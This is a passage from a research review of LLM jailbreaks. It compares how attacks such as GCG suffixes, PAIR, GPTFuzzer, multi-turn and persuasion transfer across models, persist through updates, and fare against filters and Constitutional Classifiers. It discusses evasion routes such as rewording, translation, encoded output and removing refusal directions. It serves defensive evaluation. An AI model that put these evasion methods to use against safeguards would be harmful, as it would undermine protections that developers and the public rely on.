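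Angell and colleagues used 10,000 harmless prompts to measure how similarly two models represent text. For each prompt, they listed the 100 others with the closest hidden states in each model. They then divided the number of prompts on both lists by the number on at least one. If the lists share 50 prompts, for example, the similarity is 50/150, or about 0.33.

Angell and colleagues found that stronger jailbreaks on one model were more likely to work on another, and that strength predicted transfer better when the two models had more similar representations. Among all 380 ordered pairs of models, no highly similar pair had weak transfer, though some dissimilar pairs had strong transfer. Similarity and transfer were more closely related among models with at least 14 billion parameters. Transfer also increased when the researchers made two models' representations more alike, which suggests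 that similarity is at least partly a cause of transfer.

Angell and colleagues' main analysis used a fixed set of known jailbreaks, so it shows which models are vulnerable to the same prompts. Prompts that a fuzzer has tailored to one model could transfer less well. They also warn that weak judges make transfer look stronger than it is.

Similarity seems to be a much poorer guide to transfer when the models come from different families. Wertheizer and colleagues tested whether GCG suffixes transfer better between models with more similar hidden states on harmful prompts. The rank correlation between similarity and transfer was 0.91 within a family but −0.34 between families, where three other measures of similarity also gave negative correlations. The two studies used different attacks and different measures, which may explain the disagreement.

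Wertheizer and colleagues also trained Mistral 7B so that harmful prompts would produce hidden states unlike those in another model. Suffix transfer fell from 36% to about 1%, which they take as evidence that shared representations allow transfer. The evidence is weak, because transfer fell to zero even when they left out the part of the training that pushed the representations apart and kept the parts that encourage refusal. That version refused many more harmless requests, so separating the representations may have made the defence more usable.

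A fine-tuned model often inherits weaknesses from the model it was built on. *One Leak Away* (2025) trained classifiers on the hidden states of Llama 2 7B to predict whether a jailbreak would work on fine-tuned versions of it. The classifiers were correct about 75% of the time on a version that was not used to train them. Keeping fine-tuned weights private may therefore give a company only limited protection if the original model is public.

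The request itself may also affect whether a suffix transfers. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* identifies three statistical properties that correlate strongly with transfer, one of which describes the prompt without the suffix.

#### Transfer in one direction

Jailbreaks often transfer much better from one model to another than in the opposite direction. Similarity between the models can't fully explain this difference, because it is the same in both directions. *ContextualJailbreak* (2026) describes a fuzzer that writes an imaginary conversation, including the model's own earlier replies, and sends it to the target as a single prompt. The next table shows how often, in percent, prompts found on one open model worked on another. A success is a harm score of at least 4 out of 5.

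| Source | On Qwen3 8B | On gpt-oss-20B | On Llama 3.1 70B | On gpt-oss-120B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | – | 16 | 64 | 2 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 82 | – | 70 | 24 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 92 | 8 | – | 6 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 70 | 72 | 46 | – |

Prompts from gpt-oss-120B worked on 72% of tries against the smaller gpt-oss-20B, but the reverse rate was only 24%. Size alone doesn't explain this difference. Llama 3.1 70B has more than three times as many parameters as gpt-oss-20B, yet only 8% of its prompts worked on that model. Llama was also easier to break than gpt-oss-20B in direct attacks, so a target's resistance seems to matter more than its size. Angell and colleagues averaged the two directions for each pair of models, which would hide such differences.

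*ICON* (2026), which describes a multi-turn attack, also reports strong transfer from a resistant model. Of the prompts that worked on Claude 4.5, 95.9% also worked on GPT-4o and 92.3% on Llama 4. Of those that worked on GPT-4o, 67.9% also worked on Qwen-Max. These rates cover only prompts that had already succeeded on the source model, so they don't measure how hard it was to find one.

Transfer from large models to very small ones is less consistent. In *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models*, Cai, Arunasalam and colleagues (2026) created 30,000 jailbreak prompts against three larger open models and tried them on six models with about a billion parameters or fewer. The transfer rate varied with the attack and the model, and sampling more responses barely raised it. Still, when the small models answered each GCG prompt 20 times, they often produced at least one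 unsafe response, but they hardly ever did so for harmless prompts.

Cai and colleagues use this difference to detect jailbreaks before a prompt reaches the larger model. The difference is less convincing as evidence of transfer, because some of the small models had little or no safety training and might have given unsafe answers to the same harmful requests without a jailbreak. The comparison with harmless prompts can't rule this out.

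### Attacks on text and on internal representations

Gupta and colleagues offer a general reason why some attacks can transfer and others can't. An attacker with white-box access can directly change the numbers a model uses to represent text, instead of changing the text itself. This can be very effective on that model, but other models may represent the same text with quite different numbers.

They prove this for a simple case. Suppose a model computes its output as

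f(x) = w · φ(x)

where φ(x) is a list of H numbers that represents the text x, and w is a list of weights that turns those numbers into an output. A second model gives exactly the same output for every text, but its representation is a rotated version of the first one's. Any change to the text then has the same effect on both models.

Now suppose the attacker adds a small change δ to the representation instead. The first model's output changes by w · δ. In the second model, the same δ changes the output by w · Qδ, where Q is the rotation. If the rotation is random and the attacker has chosen the best δ for the first model, the average size of the effect on the second, as a share of the effect on the first, is about

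√(2 / (πH))

This is about 1.2% for a representation with 4,096 numbers, a typical size for a small language model. Half the time, the change also pushes the output in the wrong direction.

Gupta and colleagues found the same pattern in real language models. They optimised 80 artificial vectors, inserted them before each harmful request and tried them on other models with representations of the same size. The vectors could jailbreak the model they came from but had little effect on other models, except those whose representations were already closely aligned with that model's.

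The proof doesn't show that text jailbreaks will transfer between real models, because it assumes that the two models respond identically to every text. Models from different companies don't, and Gupta and colleagues' text suffixes ranged from complete success to complete failure. Attacks on representations are usually irrelevant to an attacker who wants to break a commercial chatbot, since the service accepts text and not internal vectors.

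### From open models to commercial ones

*ContextualJailbreak* also gives the clearest recent results for transfer from an open model to leading commercial ones. The researchers took 40 conversations that had received the maximum harm score of 5 in a search on gpt-oss-120B and sent them unchanged to five closed models. The table shows the percentage of conversations that reached each score.

| Target | Score of 4 or 5 | Score of 5 |
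|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 90.0 | 27.5 |
| GPT-5 | 70.0 | 17.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70.0 | 22.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 17.5 | 7.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 15.0 | 5.0 |

All of these conversations had scored 5 on the source model, so the last column is the fairer comparison. On that measure, the transfer ratio is 0.175 for GPT-5 and 0.075 for Claude Opus 4.7. The first column still matters because a score of 4 means the model gave nearly complete instructions that a competent person could follow with a little more research.

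These rates are uncertain. With 40 conversations, a rate of 70% has a margin of error of about 14 points. The judge was gpt-oss-120B, the model the attack had targeted, and the researchers didn't check its verdicts against human labels. Choosing only conversations with the top score also favours those the judge had overrated. But the differences between companies are too large for chance alone, since the two Claude models fully refused 25 or 26 of the 40 conversations and the other three models at most four each.

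Token suffixes from Qwen3-4B hardly ever worked on GPT-5, while most of these conversations got a seriously harmful answer from it. The source models and tasks differed, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the attack family, but it fits Security Cube's finding that persuasion and disguised tasks transfer fairly well. Conversations that make a harmful request seem reasonable may transfer better because they rely on behavior that many models learn, whereas suffixes depend more on how one model processes particular tokens.

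The GPT-5 results may not hold for OpenAI's later models, since none of the random combinations Timm and colleagues tested was universal on GPT-5.5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

*Jailbreaking for the Average Jane* (2026) reports that single-message jailbreaks transferred from open models to commercial ones had a 21% success rate in a preliminary test. The paper notes that commercial services screen their inputs in undisclosed ways, so some of the failed prompts may never have reached the model.

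## Do jailbreaks survive model updates and patches?

A developer who learns of a jailbreak can retrain the model, update a content filter or release a new version. The attacker then faces a slightly different target, much as they would if they tried the same prompts on another model.

Suppose a prompt about a detective in a library gets the publisher's chatbot to name the murderer, and the publisher updates the chatbot to stop it. When the reader comes back, there are four possible outcomes:

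- The same prompt still works, word for word.
- The prompt fails, but a version with a few words changed works.
- Small changes fail too, but a new search finds a different role-play that works.
- A new search finds nothing within its query budget.

Replaying old prompts only shows whether those exact prompts still work. If the developer blocked only a prompt's opening sentence, the model would pass this test, but an attacker could get around the fix by rewriting that sentence. A tester has to alter the old prompts and also rerun the automated search for jailbreaks on the updated model to find out whether the weakness itself is gone.

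A search for jailbreaks may fail because the model is robust or because the search made too few tries. If n independent tries all fail, the true success rate per try could still be as high as about 3/n, at the 95% confidence level. After 100 failures, that upper bound is 3%. At that rate, an attacker who makes another 100 tries has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

### Jailbreaks shared online in 2023

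Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do Anything Now*, collected 1,405 jailbreak prompts shared on Reddit, Discord and other sites between December 2022 and December 2023. Five of the prompts succeeded more than 95% of the time on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the earliest of the five had been online for over 240 days. The researchers did not test that prompt repeatedly over this period, so we don't know whether it kept working throughout.

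A separate experiment replayed 55 old prompts, five from each of the 11 main groups of similar jailbreaks, on three dated snapshots of GPT-3.5. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Version of GPT-3.5 | No jailbreak | Mean of 55 prompts | Best prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 41.0 | 68.5 | 99.8 |
| June 2023 | 41.3 | 67.1 | 99.7 |
| November 2023 | 41.6 | 10.3 | 47.7 |

The June version was almost as vulnerable as the March one, while the November version stopped most of the prompts. Less common jailbreaks followed the same pattern, but three of the 129 that Shen and colleagues sampled still succeeded more than 80% of the time against the November version.

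The rate without a jailbreak is high because the test included subjects such as political lobbying and legal advice, which GPT-3.5 often answered anyway. In November, an average jailbreak prompt therefore worked much less well than asking the question directly. The November version refused to add one and one when the sum was inside a blocked prompt. Shen and colleagues suspect that OpenAI had added an undisclosed safeguard against jailbreak prompts. The safeguard seems to have reacted to the prompts' wording rather than the harmful questions, since the model answered the same questions without a jailbreak as often as before.

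Small changes to the wording weakened this safeguard. The researchers reworded the 55 prompts automatically by translating them into Chinese and back, having a language model paraphrase them, or adding typos. The mean success rate rose from 10.3% to between 27% and 39%, depending on the method, and the best prompt's rate rose from 47.7% to between 52% and 86%. On average, it took seven to ten rewordings to outperform the original prompt, and two or three for the most effective prompts.

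The reworded prompts still did slightly worse on average than plain questions, so rewording a typical prompt may only have stopped the safeguard from recognising it. The best ones did far better than plain questions, which means some old jailbreaks worked again after small changes. The experiment did not include a new search on the November version, so it can't show what a fuzzer would have found.

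### Detectors that go out of date

*JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studied how quickly a filter that detects jailbreak prompts goes out of date. The dataset has about 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts from February to December 2023. The harmless prompts come from real conversations with a chatbot, but most of the jailbreaks are simulated. About 3,000 of the jailbreaks are repeated draws from 76 prompts on one website, weighted by how users voted on them over time. Most of the rest come from Shen and colleagues' collection.

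A detector trained on the first month of data initially missed 0.2% of jailbreaks, but nine months later it missed 5.5%. Piet and colleagues then retrained it every week on all the prompts so far, using the detector's own verdicts as labels. With the threshold set to flag one harmless prompt in 1,000, the retrained detector caught 99.7% of jailbreaks over the whole period, while the one that was not retrained caught 95.8%. Having people label every prompt gave no better results.

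Self-labelling worked because popular jailbreaks changed slowly, so the detector could recognise most new ones before it was trained on them. It also depended on having enough human-labelled data at the start. With one week of that data instead of a month, the detector retrained on its own labels caught 97.3% of jailbreaks, compared with 99.8% for one retrained on human labels, when three false alarms were allowed per 1,000 harmless prompts.

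The retrained detector missed most attacks of a new kind. The researchers tested it on GCG's token suffixes and on prompts from AutoDAN, another optimisation attack, neither of which appears in the dataset. Among the prompts that drew a harmful answer, it caught 14% from GCG and 10% from AutoDAN. Weekly retraining can therefore keep up with variations on familiar human-written jailbreaks and still miss a different attack family.

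Piet and colleagues also built a monitor that checks a prompt's effect rather than its wording. When a prompt draws a harmful answer, the monitor separates the jailbreak from the request and tests the jailbreak on ten other harmful requests. If the answers cover at least five kinds of harm, it reports a universal jailbreak. It caught 79% of the successful GCG prompts and 51% of the successful AutoDAN ones. But the monitor acts only after the model has given a harmful answer, so it is more useful for helping developers find what to fix than for preventing harm.

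A model may refuse a prompt that the detector missed, so these figures don't measure how often jailbreaks succeed. Of the jailbreaks that the retrained detector missed, 43% drew no harmful answer from the small model used in the tests. The study also assumes that attackers don't know about the detector. An attacker who tests prompts against it could make it outdated much faster.

### Successive versions of GPT, Llama and Qwen

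*Robustness Over Time* (Liu, Cong and colleagues, 2026) tested successive versions of three model families with GPTFuzzer, PAIR and TAP. It reports how often each version refused, as judged by GPT-4. The table converts the results for OpenAI's models into success rates, in percent.

| Model | Version | No attack | GPTFuzzer | PAIR | TAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | June 2023 | 29 | 86 | 75 | 71 |
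| GPT-3.5 | November 2023 | 0 | 44 | 64 | 61 |
| GPT-3.5 | January 2024 | 3 | 75 | 77 | 71 |
| GPT-4 | June 2023 | 46 | 79 | 50 | 38 |
| GPT-4 | November 2023 | 9 | 66 | 45 | 31 |
| GPT-4 | January 2024 | 15 | 46 | 32 | 21 |
| GPT-4 | April 2024 | 31 | 86 | 37 | 28 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 46 | 78 | 89 | 79 |
| GPT-4o | August 2024 | 32 | 54 | 78 | 73 |
| GPT-4o | November 2024 | 28 | 45 | 78 | 65 |

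An update can undo an earlier improvement. The November 2023 version of GPT-3.5 was the most resistant of the three, as it was in Shen and colleagues' tests, but most of that resistance was gone by January. GPT-4 became more resistant over three versions, but the next update raised GPTFuzzer's success rate against it from 46% to 86%. The same update raised the success rates of PAIR and TAP by only 5 to 7 percentage points, so a tester who had used only those two would have missed most of the decline in resistance.

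GPT-4o became more resistant to jailbreaks overall, mainly to GPTFuzzer. GPTFuzzer's success rate fell by 33 percentage points between the first and last versions, compared with 12 for PAIR and 14 for TAP. This fits the idea that developers can train against known role-play templates more easily than against an attacker model that rewrites its prompts after each refusal.

The changes that made the November GPT-3.5 more resistant may also have made it worse at ordinary tasks. It followed instructions poorly and got only 19% of answers right on a simple test of whether a sentence was positive or negative, compared with 74% and 87% for the other two versions. Liu and colleagues suggest that OpenAI's new safety systems may have caused the decline, but they could not check this without access to the model's training.

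Testing a model only with plain requests can be misleading. With no attack, the smallest Qwen 1.5 model answered 75% of the harmful requests, and the smallest Qwen 3 model answered only 9%. But the three attacks worked almost as well on the newer model, succeeding on 81% to 86% of requests, compared with 83% to 88% for the older one.

Meta's small chat models gave mixed results. Llama 3 8B was more resistant than Llama 2 7B to PAIR (41% against 57%) and TAP (32% against 44%), but less resistant to GPTFuzzer (32% against 24%). The study also includes Llama models that had only been pre-trained, but their results don't show what safety training achieves. The pre-trained Llama 2 7B appeared to refuse more often than its safety-trained version, probably because the judge counted incoherent or irrelevant text as a refusal.

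Liu and colleagues conclude that updates do not consistently make models more robust, and the results support this. It is less clear whether the researchers tested the same prompts on every version or ran each attack's search again. One part of the paper describes creating prompts with separate models and then testing them on every version, while another describes attacks that refine their prompts using the target's responses. The table shows how long individual prompts last if the researchers reused them, or how long the methods last if they reran the searches.

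The versions may also differ in much more than their safety training. For example, the later GPT-4 versions have the release dates of GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI introduced as a new model rather than a patch to the old one.

### Older models against newer ones

Comparisons between different models are even weaker evidence of whether a particular update worked. In Security Cube, the benchmark that Xu and colleagues describe in *SoK*, the average attack success rate was 61% for the two models from 2023, 44% for the four from 2024 and 36% for the four from 2025. This decline depends heavily on which models the researchers chose. Qwen3-235B, from 2025, averaged 61.8%, almost the same as Mistral 7B from 2023, while the most resistant model was o1-mini, from 2024. The results do show that some developers now build much more resistant models than were available in 2023.

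Unit 42 made a rare but very informal comparison of two releases from one model family. Its researchers tested the first in 2024 and the second, about four versions later, for their 2026 article. They report that their random edits succeeded at comparable rates on both, but they give no figures for the earlier release and say that this was not a controlled study. The result is weak evidence that simple edits keep working, though it is a reason to check.

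### Training on the jailbreaks that testers find

The most direct way to patch a model is to collect successful jailbreaks, pair each with a refusal and train the model on the pairs, in the hope that it learns to recognise the weakness and not just the examples. When Xu and colleagues trained two small models this way on HarmBench, GPTFuzzer almost stopped working, but the multi-turn attack ActorBreaker remained fairly effective.

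Liu and colleagues fine-tuned a small Qwen 2 model on about 20,000 safety examples. The model became much better at refusing harmful requests, both with and without an attack, but worse at three ordinary language tasks. Developers therefore have to test harmless uses too, or they may mistake a less useful model for a safer one.

Retraining a large model is slow and expensive, so developers can respond faster by updating a filter. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested how well this works when the developer has seen only one successful example of each of six attack strategies, including PAIR, ciphers and gradual escalation. From each example, a language model generated up to 1,000 similar prompts for other harmful requests. The researchers then fine-tuned an input filter on these prompts and harmless ones.

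Averaged over three target models, the updated filter cut the success rate of new prompts using the same strategies by 99.6%, and that of unseen variants by 93.6%. An unseen variant might, for example, use a different cipher from the one in the examples used to update the filter, or hide a request in an unfinished paragraph instead of a table or a program. The updated filter refused hardly any more harmless prompts than before.

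The full set of machine-written examples cut the attack success rate across both tests from about 12% to about 1.3%. A simpler defence, which blocked prompts matching certain text patterns, did well on the original strategies but much worse on the variants, as one would expect of a fix that depends on exact wording.

These results are encouraging for small variations, but Peng and colleagues chose the variants in advance, and no attacker searched for prompts that could beat the updated filter. They acknowledge that someone who knew how the defence worked might design an attack to evade it, and that other promising defences have been broken within hours of release.

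Even a 93.6% reduction in success rate may not stop a fuzzer. If a variant worked half the time before the update, it would work 3.2% of the time afterwards, and 100 independent tries would still have a 96% chance of at least one success. A rapid update helps most when an attacker needs many harmful answers over a long period, because the developer can respond before much harm is done, but it comes too late if one answer is enough to cause serious harm.

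### What a controlled test would need

None of these studies tests a known fix to a commercial model under controlled conditions. That would require comparing the same model immediately before and after the fix, with the same requests, judge and query budget. The testers would replay the old prompts, try close variants and run a new search for each attack family. They would also need to send harmless requests to check whether the model had started refusing more requests in general.

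Outside researchers can seldom do this, because companies rarely disclose what they changed. Shen and colleagues had to infer that OpenAI had added a safeguard. Franco's tests of Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, which are among the newest models, come close, but the attacker model changed along with the target. It is therefore still unclear how long encoding, persuasion or multi-turn attacks outlast a targeted fix on a current commercial model. Unit 42 recommends fuzzing a system again whenever its model, prompts or filters change. Companies that do so could supply much of the missing evidence by publishing their results.

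### Models that nobody can patch

A company that runs its own model can replace it for every customer at once if it also retires the old version. OpenAI kept dated versions available, which let researchers compare them. Liu and colleagues point out that the default GPT-4 was still the June 2023 version, the most vulnerable of the four to PAIR and TAP. Customers who did not choose a version got none of the later improvements.

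The developer of an open-weight model can publish a safer version and delete the old one from its website, but it cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded. A jailbreak that works on one of those copies will keep working for as long as someone keeps the file. A business that uses the model can switch to the new version or add a filter, although Unit 42 notes that some companies run open models with very little protection.

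An attacker who has a model's weights has no reason to update or patch it. They can keep the weakest version, search it for jailbreaks with no query limit, and try the resulting prompts on newer models. They may not even need a jailbreak, since they can remove the model's refusal direction so that it stops refusing.

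## What survives when filters and expert testers are added

Commercial products usually add other safeguards around the model, so a jailbreak that works on the model alone must also get past those.

For example, a role-play prompt that would get the publisher's chatbot to name the murderer may still fail because an input filter detects the role-play or an output filter detects the name. The reader could ask for the reply in Morse code to get past the output filter, but the input filter could also detect that unusual request.

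If safeguards failed independently, their failure rates would multiply. An attack that gets past the input filter 30% of the time, the model 50% of the time and the output filter 20% of the time would succeed on 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 3% of tries. But safeguards can share weaknesses. If the filters and the model's safety training all cover Yoruba badly, a request in Yoruba may get past all three, and the true rate will be higher than 3%.

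Account monitoring and rate limits restrict how many times an attacker can try. An attack with a 1% chance per try will almost certainly succeed within 500 independent tries. If the provider suspends the account after ten tries, the chance falls to about 10%, although the attacker may be able to open another account.

### Which attacks the filters stop

For Security Cube, Xu and colleagues added five defences, one at a time, to Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. They measured the share of an attack's successes that each defence stopped:

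(success rate without the defence − success rate with it) / success rate without it

The table gives results for three of the defences as percentages, with Mistral first and Llama second. LlamaGuard screens the prompt before the model answers. Hidden State Guard also screens prompts, but by examining the model's internal representation of them. CircuitBreaker is a form of fine-tuning.

| Attack | LlamaGuard | Hidden State Guard | CircuitBreaker |
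|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-Adaptive | 99 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 90 / 90 |
| GPTFuzzer | 98 / 96 | 99 / 100 | 97 / 87 |
| Best-of-N (random edits) | 98 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 94 / 91 |
| CodeAttacker | 96 / 93 | 100 / 100 | 80 / 29 |
| MultiJail (translation) | 87 / 72 | 20 / 49 | 86 / 78 |
| CipherChat | 90 / 22 | 100 / 100 | 60 / 100 |
| ReNeLLM | 59 / 27 | 99 / 100 | 69 / 61 |
| Persuasion (PAP) | 33 / 36 | 100 / 100 | 68 / 96 |
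| PAIR | 25 / 0 | 96 / 97 | 47 / 76 |
| ActorBreaker (multi-turn) | 21 / 52 | 32 / 46 | 63 / 24 |

LlamaGuard stopped nearly all the successes that relied on templates, suffixes or random edits, but it did much worse against prompts written in ordinary prose for each request. On the unprotected Mistral, GPTFuzzer succeeded more often (85%) than PAIR (79.5%) or ActorBreaker (76%). With LlamaGuard in place, GPTFuzzer would succeed on 1–2% of requests, while PAIR and ActorBreaker would each succeed on about 60%.

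Hidden State Guard blocked at least 96% of the successful jailbreaks from 11 of the 13 attacks, but it was weak against translation and ActorBreaker. It requires access to the model's internals. Xu and colleagues say such defences still need testing against attackers who design prompts to evade them.

A defence that works on one model can fail on another. SelfReminder, which adds safety instructions to the prompt, stopped 94% of the persuasion attack's successes on Llama but only 1% on Mistral. Xu and colleagues suggest that how well the reminder works depends on how effective the model's own safety training is.

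*JailbreakRadar* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found a similar split between fixed and varied prompts. The study ran 17 attacks on nine models, using 160 questions that break providers' usage policies, and tested eight defences separately and together. The table gives average success rates in percent.

| Attack | No defence | PromptGuard | Llama Guard 3 | All eight defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
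| LLM-Adaptive | 87 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| AutoDAN | 70 | 0 | 36 | 0 |
| GPTFuzzer | 58 | 1 | 18 | 0 |
| GCG (token suffix) | 57 | 12 | 17 | 2 |
| TAP | 65 | 59 | 38 | 19 |
| PAIR | 64 | 56 | 33 | 16 |
| COLD (paraphrase) | 45 | 39 | 25 | 17 |
| DrAttack | 63 | 57 | 41 | 36 |

LLM-Adaptive was the strongest attack without defences, but it stopped working altogether when PromptGuard, a small classifier trained to recognise jailbreaks, screened the prompts. Chu and colleagues explain that attacks built from a fixed set of seeds produce prompts that resemble one another and differ from ordinary questions. A fuzzer that mutates old templates has this weakness however many variants it makes. PAIR, TAP, COLD and DrAttack don't start from such seeds.

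GCG also starts without a template, but its suffixes don't look like normal text. Filtering out prompts with improbable wording cut GCG's success rate from 57% to 9%.

The rates in the last column probably overstate how much serious harm gets through. Without any jailbreak, the models answered 42% of the questions on average, including 86% of those about political activities and 8% of those about terrorism. Some of the remaining successes may be answers that neither the model nor the filters treat as dangerous.

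### Tests of the full pipeline

In *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, Xin, Chen and colleagues (2026) define a successful jailbreak as one whose prompt passes the input filter and gets a harmful answer that passes the output filter. They tested ten attacks on seven models with six filters, and nearly every attack could be detected by at least one filter. When OpenAI's reasoning model o3 acted as the filter, it usually let through less than 5% of an attack's prompts.

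Multi-turn attacks did much worse here than in Security Cube. LlamaGuard let through only 4% of conversations from Crescendo, the gradual-escalation attack, on GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo. Xin and colleagues say the completed conversation is recognisably harmful even though the attack builds up slowly. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because the studies used different attacks and Xin and colleagues ran LlamaGuard on replies as well as prompts.

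They also counted every prompt an attack produced, including those that would have failed on the model anyway. A prompt that states its harmful aim openly is easy for both a filter and a model to reject, so including such prompts makes a filter look better than it would if tested only on successful jailbreaks, as in Security Cube.

A filter can also catch more attacks by flagging more of everything. Xin and colleagues tested for this with 417 plainly worded harmful prompts and 417 harmless ones on the same topics. The table shows the percentage of each set that the filters flagged.

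| Filter | Harmful prompts flagged | Harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard | 100 | 100 |
| o3 | 99 | 14 |
| GradSafe | 97 | 12 |
| LlamaGuard | 96 | 6 |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 77 | 5 |
| InjecGuard | 47 | 6 |

In one study, PromptGuard flagged everything, so its detections there don't show that it can recognise a jailbreak. But in *JailbreakRadar*, it missed most of DrAttack's successful prompts. The two teams probably set it up differently, perhaps by counting different labels as a detection.

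The harmless prompts, such as a request for a history of bomb technology, were deliberately difficult, so filters would make fewer mistakes on everyday questions. The results for LlamaGuard and o3 are also weak evidence about filters in general. The open filter in Unit 42's test labelled at least 97% of randomly edited weapons requests as harmless.

Xin and colleagues tested no attacks designed to get past these filters, and their limited query budget ruled out large numbers of attempts. Their pipeline also had no account monitoring or rate limits. The study therefore shows that adding a filter stops many existing jailbreaks, but it did not test what a fuzzer could find by searching against the whole pipeline.

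### The cost to ordinary users

Hong and colleagues ran their attacks, including the search-based ones, against the protected model as a whole. They also gave each protected model ordinary tasks to measure how much the defence reduced its usefulness. The next table covers six of the nine defences in PromptSecurity. The first four rows are averages for the commercial models, and the last two are averages for the open ones.

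| Defence | Harmful answers without it (%) | With it (%) | Change in multiple-choice accuracy (points) | Change in meeting written instructions (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output filter | 26.5 | 2.7 | −60.6 | −71.5 |
| Back-translation | 26.5 | 4.6 | −78.5 | −51.9 |
| JailGuard | 26.6 | 16.5 | −18.2 | −30.8 |
| SmoothLLM | 26.5 | 22.8 | −2.8 | −5.9 |
| PrimeGuard | 37.9 | 6.9 | −4.0 | −11.7 |
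| RPO | 37.9 | 41.2 | −1.8 | −2.0 |

The output filter removed about 90% of the harmful answers but reduced accuracy on harmless multiple-choice questions from 89.2% to 28.6%. This crude filter checks whether a reply resembles a refusal, then looks for phrases on a fixed list. Its results show the danger of judging a filter only by the attacks it stops, but they are weak evidence of how much a trained classifier would reduce accuracy on harmless questions.

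PrimeGuard, which assesses a request's intent and risk before the model answers, achieved a much better balance. It cut GPTFuzzer's success rate on the open models from an average of 85% to about 4%. But GPTFuzzer was limited to ten queries per request, and a longer search might have succeeded more often.

Refusal rates alone can understate how much a defense harms ordinary use. Back-translation tries to reconstruct the user's request from the model's answer. It raised refusals of the harmless written tasks by less than 3 points on the commercial models, but the answers followed far fewer of the user's instructions, which often made them useless.

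RPO, a defence that adds optimised safety text to the prompt, may make a model less safe. It turned a safe response into a harmful one in 17.7% of cases, according to the main judge's ratings. Two other judges' ratings showed slightly fewer harmful answers overall with RPO, so it is unclear whether the defence helps or harms.

### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

Trained classifiers can be much more selective, especially on a narrow subject. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes filters that Anthropic developed to stop Claude from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The developers wrote a "constitution" listing permitted and prohibited kinds of content, then used language models to generate training examples from it, including translations, paraphrases and jailbreaks.

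One classifier screens the prompt and another screens the reply. After every token, the second estimates whether the complete reply will be harmful, so it can stop the reply partway through.

Sharma and colleagues report that their system strongly resisted human testers and refused few harmless requests, but these results come from different versions of it. They invited 405 people to attack an early prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. In an estimated 3,000-plus hours of attempts, nobody got answers to all ten test questions with even half the detail an unprotected model would give. However, this prototype refused far too many harmless requests.

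An improved version of the classifiers, aimed at chemical weapons, raised the refusal rate on real traffic by only 0.38 percentage points and needed 23.7% more computing power. In automated tests with unfamiliar jailbreaks, the protected model refused over 95% of attempts, compared with 14% without the classifiers. This is good evidence that the classifiers block a fixed set of attacks, but weaker evidence that they stop an attacker who can keep trying.

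*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) found two weaknesses in that design. Attackers could scatter the pieces of a request through harmless text, which made it hard for the input classifier to recognise. They could also get the model to disguise its answer so that it looked innocent to a classifier that could not see the question. Two attacks of this general kind also made the model's answers worse, reducing Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a difficult science test from 74.2% to 32.3% in one case and 49% in the other.

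The successor evaluates each reply together with the conversation that led to it. Running a large classifier on every conversation takes a lot of compute, so Cunningham and colleagues added a first check that uses the protected model's internal activations and needs little compute. This check sends about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier, and the system combines the scores from both.

Human testers attacked four versions, using eight questions about weapons for each. A "high-risk" jailbreak got the model to answer more than five of the eight with at least half the detail an unprotected model gave.

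| Version | Attack queries | High-risk jailbreaks | Per million queries | Refusals on real traffic | Computing cost (old design = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old design, separate input and output checks | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Question and reply judged together | 226,000 | 2 | 8.9 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Same, with a small classifier first | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Final version | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

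Testers attacked the final version for an estimated 1,736 hours and found one high-risk jailbreak, which took 30 hours to find. The final version refused about one in 2,000 real requests. Its biggest clear gain is in computation, which fell to 3.5% of what the old design used.

The evidence for greater resistance is weaker because high-risk jailbreaks are so rare. At the old design's rate, testers would have found about 3.7 in 198,000 queries on average, but if discoveries were independent, they would still have found one or none about 12% of the time. The three newer versions together had eight in 993,000 queries, less than half the old rate, which is better evidence that judging the question and reply together helps. However, the bounty rules and questions changed between tests, which could explain part of the difference.

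Refusals fell from 0.38% in 2025 to 0.05% with the new design, but Anthropic's later implementation of the old design refused only 0.073% of real traffic. Most of the drop therefore seems to have come from changes made before the classifiers began judging questions and replies together, or from differences in how the two studies measured refusals.

No participant found a universal jailbreak that got the final version to answer all eight questions at the required level of detail. Participants also found none for the version that runs a small classifier first, but experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for it with substantial effort and automated tools. One group's failure to find a jailbreak therefore doesn't prove that a more skilled or better equipped group would also fail.

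### How long experts need

The *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers two years of tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that works with leading AI companies. The institute's experts found universal jailbreaks for every system they tested. Under these jailbreaks, the systems gave prohibited information about as accurately as a similarly capable model without safeguards.

An expert took about 10 minutes to find and apply a jailbreak for questions about biological misuse on one system released in 2024 or 2025. For another system, released six months later, the experts had to develop a new jailbreak, which took over 7 hours, or roughly 40 times as long. The finished attacks worked about equally well.

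These two systems would have almost the same success rate, which measures how well an attack works after someone has found it. Search time measures how hard the attack was to find, and reflects the attacker's skill and effort, which a test with a fixed set of prompts doesn't measure. It can keep rising after the best attack's success rate has stopped changing.

Human testers sent about 53,000 queries for each high-risk jailbreak they found in Anthropic's old design, close to the 50,000 that GPTFuzzer allowed for one long automated search in 2023. A fuzzer might need many more, because a person's carefully chosen query is probably more likely to succeed. But a program can send 50,000 queries far faster than people can, unless rate limits or account suspensions stop it.

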